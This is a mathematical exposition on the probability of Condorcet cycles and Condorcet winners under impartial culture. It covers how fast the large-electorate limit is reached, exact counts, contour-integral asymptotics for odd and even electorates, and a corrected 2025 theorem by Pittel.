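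These results also have a consequence that doesn't depend on impartial culture. If a random profile has a positive probability of having no α-dominating committee, at least one such profile must exist. So for every committee size s and every α above 1/2 − 1/(2s), some profiles have no α-dominating committee of that size. For committees of two, this lowers the share above which researchers knew of such profiles from one third to one quarter. It also rules out one way to prove a conjecture that every profile has a committee of two that is α-winning for α = 1/3. A proof can't rely on finding, for each outsider, a single member whom a third of voters prefer to that outsider, because in some profiles no committee of two meets this condition.

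## How fast the large-electorate limit is reached, 2025

With three alternatives and an odd number of voters n, the probability of a cycle rises towards Guilbaud's limit of 8.774 per cent as n grows, and the remaining gap is almost exactly proportional to 1/n.

| Voters (n) | Paradox probability | Gap below the limit (percentage points) | Gap × n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.556% | 3.218 | 9.7 |
| 101 | 8.690% | 0.0839 | 8.5 |
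| 201 | 8.732% | 0.0421 | 8.5 |
| 601 | 8.760% | 0.01405 | 8.4 |
| 19,999 | 8.77356% | 0.000422 | 8.4 |

Doubling the electorate therefore halves the gap. With 85 voters, the probability is within a tenth of a percentage point of the limit, so for most purposes the limit is accurate enough for an odd electorate of that size.

Longer lists behave the same way, but the gap is wider. In the table that Harrison-Trainor compiled from earlier work, the probability of a Condorcet winner among seven alternatives is 0.670 for 9 voters and 0.654 for 15, against a limit of 0.631. Multiplying each gap by n gives 0.35 and 0.34. For five alternatives the products are 0.25 and 0.24, and for three they are both about 0.09. With 15 voters, the limit is thus off by 0.6 per cent of the true value for three alternatives and by 3.5 per cent for seven. (The table's entry for 13 voters and six alternatives, 0.70194,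 breaks the pattern. The recursion for even m gives 0.70794, so one digit is probably wrong.)

### Exact counts for thousands of voters

The last row of the first table comes from an exact count. In *Counting Condorcet* (2022), Embar and Zeilberger found a way to count cyclic profiles of three alternatives. The computation it requires grows only in proportion to n.

Write the number of voters as 2k − 1, and consider the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Three rankings oppose this cycle in two of its three comparisons: ACB, BAC and CBA. Record how many voters hold each of them. Then record, for each of the three contests, how many votes the winner has beyond the k it needs. These six numbers always add up to k − 2. Conversely, any six non-negative whole numbers with that sum correspond to exactly one way of dividing the voters among the six rankings. Counting the possibilities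 is then a textbook exercise, and doubling the answer for the opposite cycle gives

2 × (k + 3)!/[5! (k − 2)!]

sets of totals with a cycle. For three voters this is 2 and for five it is 12.

If every set of totals is equally likely, dividing by the number of sets finishes the calculation and leads again to the limit of 1/16. Under impartial culture, each set needs its multinomial weight, which produces five nested sums. A general theory guarantees that sums of this type satisfy a recurrence, and Embar and Zeilberger found one by fitting it to computed values. It gives the number of cyclic profiles for each odd electorate from the numbers for the three before it. For seven voters, for example, it combines the 540 cyclic profiles for five voters with the 12 for three:

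(484/9) × 540 − 670 × 12 = 21,000.

For 19,999 voters the count is an integer with 15,562 digits.

Exact counts confirm the pattern but do not show why it holds. They also cover only three alternatives, since Embar and Zeilberger left cases with more alternatives for later work.

### One voter as a polynomial

In 2025, Caizergues and colleagues derived the speed of convergence to the large-electorate limit for any fixed number of alternatives. They used analytic combinatorics, a branch of mathematics that represents counts as the coefficients of a function and studies that function with calculus.

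With three alternatives, let x mark a ballot on which B stands above A, and let y mark a ballot on which C does. One random voter then corresponds to the polynomial

F(x, y) = 1/3 + x/6 + y/6 + xy/3.

The first term is the probability that A comes first, the last is the probability that A comes last, and the other two cover the ballots with A in the middle. The four terms correspond to the four groups of voters that Gehrlein and Fishburn used in 1976.

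Multiplying polynomials adds exponents, so F(x, y)ⁿ describes n independent voters. The coefficient of xⁱyʲ is the probability that exactly i voters prefer B to A and exactly j prefer C to A. A is the Condorcet winner when i and j are both below n/2. For three voters, both exponents can be at most 1, which leaves four terms of F³:

1/27 + x/18 + y/18 + xy/6.

The coefficients add up to 17/54, and multiplying by three for the three alternatives gives 17/18 once more.

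The polynomial method is no faster than older methods for small electorates. Caizergues and colleagues report that expanding the polynomial for 100 voters and three alternatives took 22 seconds on a laptop processor. Expansion takes longer with more alternatives, because m alternatives need a polynomial with 2ᵐ⁻¹ terms. The method's advantage comes from using the polynomial without expanding it.

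### From coefficients to a contour integral

Cauchy's coefficient formula uses an integral to extract a coefficient from a polynomial. The average of xʲ over a circle in the complex plane centred on zero is 0 for every integer j except j = 0, where it is 1. Dividing the polynomial by xᴸ and averaging over the circle therefore gives the coefficient of xᴸ.

A wins for a whole range of exponents, so the calculation needs the sum of all the coefficients up to a cut-off. Multiplying by 1/(1 − x) = 1 + x + x² + … does the adding, because the coefficient of xᴸ in the product is the sum of the original coefficients from 0 to L. Doing the same for y gives

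Pr(A wins) = (1/(2πi)²) ∮∮ F(x, y)ⁿ / [(1 − x)(1 − y) xʰ yʰ] dx dy,

where h is n/2 rounded up to a whole number and i is now the square root of −1. The formula is exact, and n appears only in exponents.

When n is large, almost all of the integral comes from a small region near x = y = 1. Apart from the factors 1 − x and 1 − y, the integrand is roughly the n-th power of F(x, y)/√(xy). For positive real x and y, this ratio has its minimum, 1, at x = y = 1. The minimum is there by symmetry, because each ranking is as likely as its reverse and so replacing x and y by 1/x and 1/y leaves the ratio unchanged. When x and y move round the unit circle, the absolute value of the ratio is largest at the same point. The point is called a saddle point because the absolute value rises away from it in one direction and falls in the other, like the surface of a saddle.

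Let s and t be the angles of x and y on the circle. The ratio is then

(2/3) cos((s + t)/2) + (1/3) cos((s − t)/2) ≈ 1 − (s² + t² + 2st/3)/8,

and its n-th power is close to exp(−n(s² + t² + 2st/3)/8). Only angles up to a small multiple of 1/√n matter. The exponential is that of a bell curve, and the coefficient of st contains the correlation of 1/3 between A's two margins. The normal limit of 1968 thus emerges from the polynomial without the central limit theorem.

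The factor 1/(1 − x) becomes infinite at the saddle point, x = 1, so Caizergues and colleagues bend the path slightly to avoid it. They call this the critical case, and it arises because A has an even chance in every contest.

If a culture puts A at a disadvantage in every contest, the saddle point can lie below 1, away from the infinite factor, and A's chance of winning then falls exponentially. In Embar and Zeilberger's figures, when CBA has probability 3/8 and every other ranking 1/8, the probability of a cycle falls from 1.68 per cent with 59 voters to 0.89 per cent with 79, or by about 3 per cent for each extra voter. Voters in this culture are expected to split 5/8 to 3/8 in each contest. The chance that the less favoured candidate wins such a contest shrinks by a factor of about 2√(5/8 × 3/8) = 0.968 per voter, which accounts for the fall.

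### Odd and even electorates

For impartial culture, Caizergues and colleagues prove that the probability that a given alternative is the Condorcet winner is

a₀ + a₁/√n + O(1/n).

Here a₀ is P(m, ∞)/m, and O(1/n) stands for an error of at most a constant times 1/n. For a given m, the coefficient a₁ is zero for all odd n and has the same negative value for all even n.

With odd n, the error has no 1/√n term for two reasons. A correction of that size usually comes from skewness, and impartial culture has none, because each ranking is as likely as its reverse. It can also come from the fact that vote margins are whole numbers while the bell curve is continuous. But an odd electorate has margins of …, −3, −1, 1, 3, …, so the line between winning and losing falls exactly halfway between two possible results. What is left is of order 1/n. Carrying the expansion one term further for three alternatives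 gives, for odd n,

P(3, n) ≈ P(3, ∞) + 3/(8√2 π n) = 0.91226 + 0.0844/n.

This constant agrees with the last column of the first table. For 19,999 voters, the approximation matches Embar and Zeilberger's exact probability to nine decimal places.

When n is even, two alternatives can tie, with probability about √(2/(πn)) for any given pair. The bell curve in effect counts half of that probability as wins for A, but a Condorcet winner needs a strict majority in every contest. So for each contest, A's chance of being the Condorcet winner falls by half the probability that A ties that contest and wins all its others.

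With three alternatives, A has two rivals, and after a tie with one it beats the other about half the time. The loss is therefore

1/2 × 2 × 1/2 × √(2/(πn)) = 1/√(2πn),

which makes a₁ = −1/√(2π), or −0.399. Caizergues and colleagues give a₁ for any m as an integral over m − 1 variables. Integration by parts turns it into the same count of ties:

a₁ = −((m − 1)/√(2π)) × Pr(m − 2 standard normal variables with pairwise correlation 1/4 are all positive).

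The correlation is 1/4 instead of 1/3 because a tie with one rival rules out the cases in which A is far ahead of everyone or far behind, and those cases contribute much of the correlation. For four alternatives a₁ is −0.347, and for five it is −0.296. Multiplying a₁ by m, to cover every possible winner, gives −1.20 for three alternatives, −1.39 for four and −1.48 for five.

The next table compares each even-sized electorate with the odd-sized one just above it. The values for even n include the next term of the expansion, which is about 0.42/n for three alternatives.

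| Even electorate | P(3, n) | Odd electorate | P(3, n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.797 | 101 | 0.913 |
| 1,000 | 0.875 | 1,001 | 0.912 |
| 10,000 | 0.900 | 10,001 | 0.912 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.911 | 1,000,001 | 0.912 |

An electorate with an odd number of voters needs 85 to come within a tenth of a percentage point of the limit, while one with an even number needs about 1.4 million.

The difference comes from how ties are counted, not from how cyclic opinions are. If a fair coin settled every tied contest, each alternative would get back half of the tie probability, and the 1/√n term would vanish. If a tie counted in an alternative's favor, as it does for a weak winner, a₁ would have the same size but be positive. Anyone who compares simulated frequencies for, say, 100 and 101 voters should first check how the program treats ties, because that choice shifts the result by more than the probability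 of the paradox itself.

### When both numbers grow

The expansion holds for a fixed number of alternatives, m. The constant in the O(1/n) term depends on m, and the theorem gives no bound on how fast it grows, so the expansion may not hold if m increases along with n. Caizergues and colleagues do not treat this double limit, and they list the behaviour for large m as future work.

Pittel studied how fast the limit is reached in a paper whose corrected text dates from August 2025. The normal approximation of the 1960s starts from the number of voters who hold each ranking. With m candidates there are m! such counts, far more than the number of voters once m is even moderately large, so Pittel used independent scores instead.

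Let A's scores from the n voters be x₁ to xₙ, each between 0 and 1, so that voter i prefers A to a given rival with probability xᵢ. Once the scores are fixed, A's votes against that rival are independent, with mean Σxᵢ and variance Σxᵢ(1 − xᵢ). The number that matters is A's expected lead, measured in standard deviations:

y = (Σxᵢ − n/2)/√(Σxᵢ(1 − xᵢ)).

A then beats the rival with probability close to Φ(y), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The voters' probabilities differ, so the central limit theorem for identically distributed variables does not apply. Pittel instead used Carl-Gustav Esseen's inequality, which bounds the error by a constant divided by the standard deviation of the vote. Since xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) averages 1/6, that standard deviation is typically about √(n/6), so the bound is of order 1/√n.

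The scores are themselves random, so y varies from draw to draw. The numerator has variance n/12 and the square of the denominator averages n/6. In a large electorate y is therefore approximately normal with mean 0 and variance 1/2, and its density is e^(−y²)/√π. Averaging the probability that A beats all m − 1 rivals, and multiplying by m, gives

P(m, n) = (m/√π) ∫ Φ(y)ᵐ⁻¹ e^(−y²) dy + an error of order m²/√n.

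The integral is May's, and the variable t in its earlier derivation corresponds to y. An error of order 1/√n in the probability of beating one rival can grow by a factor of up to m − 1 when that probability is raised to the power m − 1. Multiplying by m then gives an error of order at most m²/√n.

This error goes to zero when n is much larger than m⁴. May's integral also goes to zero as m grows, so under that condition the probability of a winner does too. For the probability to fall at the same rate as the integral, the error must be small compared with √(8π ln m)/m, which requires n to be much larger than m⁶/ln m.

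| Alternatives (m) | m⁴ | m⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 25 | 390,625 | 244 million |
| 100 | 100 million | 1 trillion |

The theorem is much weaker between the two thresholds. For example, if n is about m⁵, the error term is of order 1/√m, which is far larger than the integral.

### A corrected theorem

Earlier versions of Pittel's paper concluded the opposite, that a Condorcet winner becomes certain when voters and alternatives increase together in this way. Élie de Panafieu, one of Caizergues's co-authors, found what Pittel calls "a consequential error" in the original manuscript. Papers that cite the earlier versions may still repeat the old result or its accompanying bounds.

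The corrected text still seems to contain part of the problem. The statement of the theorem has the weight e^(−y²/2) where it should have e^(−y²)/√π. With e^(−y²/2), m times the integral equals √(2π), about 2.5, for every m, which cannot be a probability. The proof has the correct weight.

Pittel does not describe the original error, but the misprint suggests it was probably giving y a variance of 1 instead of 1/2. The density of y would then be e^(−y²/2)/√(2π), and m times the integral would be exactly 1, making a winner certain. Φ(y), A's chance of beating a given rival, would be equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, as it is with a single voter, who always has a favourite. The variance is smaller because many voters partly cancel one another out, and P(m, ∞) declines only because of this smaller variance.

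The corrected paper also contains Pittel's bound on May's integral. Like the two older bounds, it exceeds the integral's true order of magnitude, √(ln m)/m. The next table shows by how much, ignoring constant factors.

| Bound | Order | Excess at m = 1,000 | Excess at m = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari, 2005 | 1/√m | 12 times | 269 times |
| De Panafieu, 2025 | (ln m)^1.5/m | 6.9 times | 13.8 times |
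| Pittel, 2025 | √(ln m) × ln ln m/m | 1.9 times | 2.6 times |

Pittel quotes the first bound with an extra factor of ln m, but the 2005 argument works without it. De Panafieu derived the second bound using generating functions and told Pittel about it privately.

### Between a small committee and m⁴ voters

Pittel asks whether the condition that n be much larger than m⁴ can be relaxed. Kim and Shin's 2026 theorem shows that it can for the qualitative conclusion. The probability of a Condorcet winner is at most P(m, 3) for every electorate of three or more, so it goes to zero as the number of candidates grows, whether or not the electorate grows too.

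By the same theorem, for odd n, P(m, n) lies above P(m, ∞) and below P(m, n₀) for every smaller odd n₀. Choosing n₀ = 99 gives an upper bound of order 1/m^0.98 for every larger odd electorate. If n increases without limit along with m, n₀ can be arbitrarily large, which brings the exponent as close to 1 as desired. So for odd electorates the probability is then 1/m apart from a factor that grows more slowly than any power of m, however slowly n grows.

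That factor is still unknown for most combinations of m and n. For a fixed odd number of voters, the power law gives the answer, including its constant. For n well above m⁶/ln m, Pittel's theorem and May's integral give √(8π ln m)/m. No published theorem gives the exact rate between these two regions, which includes every case where n and m are of similar size.

The fourth power in Pittel's condition probably comes from the method of proof. Esseen's inequality allows the same error for every set of scores, but a winner among many alternatives almost always has scores that make it very likely to win each contest. For such scores, the normal approximation to its chance of losing is off by much less than 1/√n. Known values support this. With seven alternatives and 15 voters, m²/√n is about 12.7, but the actual error is 0.023.

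The fixed-electorate formula hints at where the two regimes meet. Its power of m can be split into two factors:

1/m^((n−1)/(n+1)) = (1/m) × m^(2/(n+1)).

The second factor is large when n is small compared with ln m and approaches 1 when n is much larger than ln m. For 1,000 alternatives, it is 32 with three voters, 2.7 with 13 and 1.15 with 101. If the constants in the formula do not change much as n grows, the large-electorate rate should apply once n is many times ln m, which for 1,000 alternatives means hundreds of voters rather than a trillion. This is a heuristic, since the power law was proved for fixed n and its error terms may grow with n.

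More recent papers focus on long lists with a fixed number of voters. The thresholds of Lin and colleagues for committees of alternatives hold when n is large but fixed and m grows. *On the Cardinality of the Smith Set Under Impartial Culture* (2026), from October, studies the top cycle, also known as the Smith set, for a fixed odd number of voters. It resolves a conjecture by Lin and colleagues about how often this set includes every alternative, and proves that the set is exponentially unlikely to contain, say, half of a long list. Bell's theorem had covered the top cycle only for very large electorates. The new results apply to committees of three or five voters, but don't address the case where n and m both grow.
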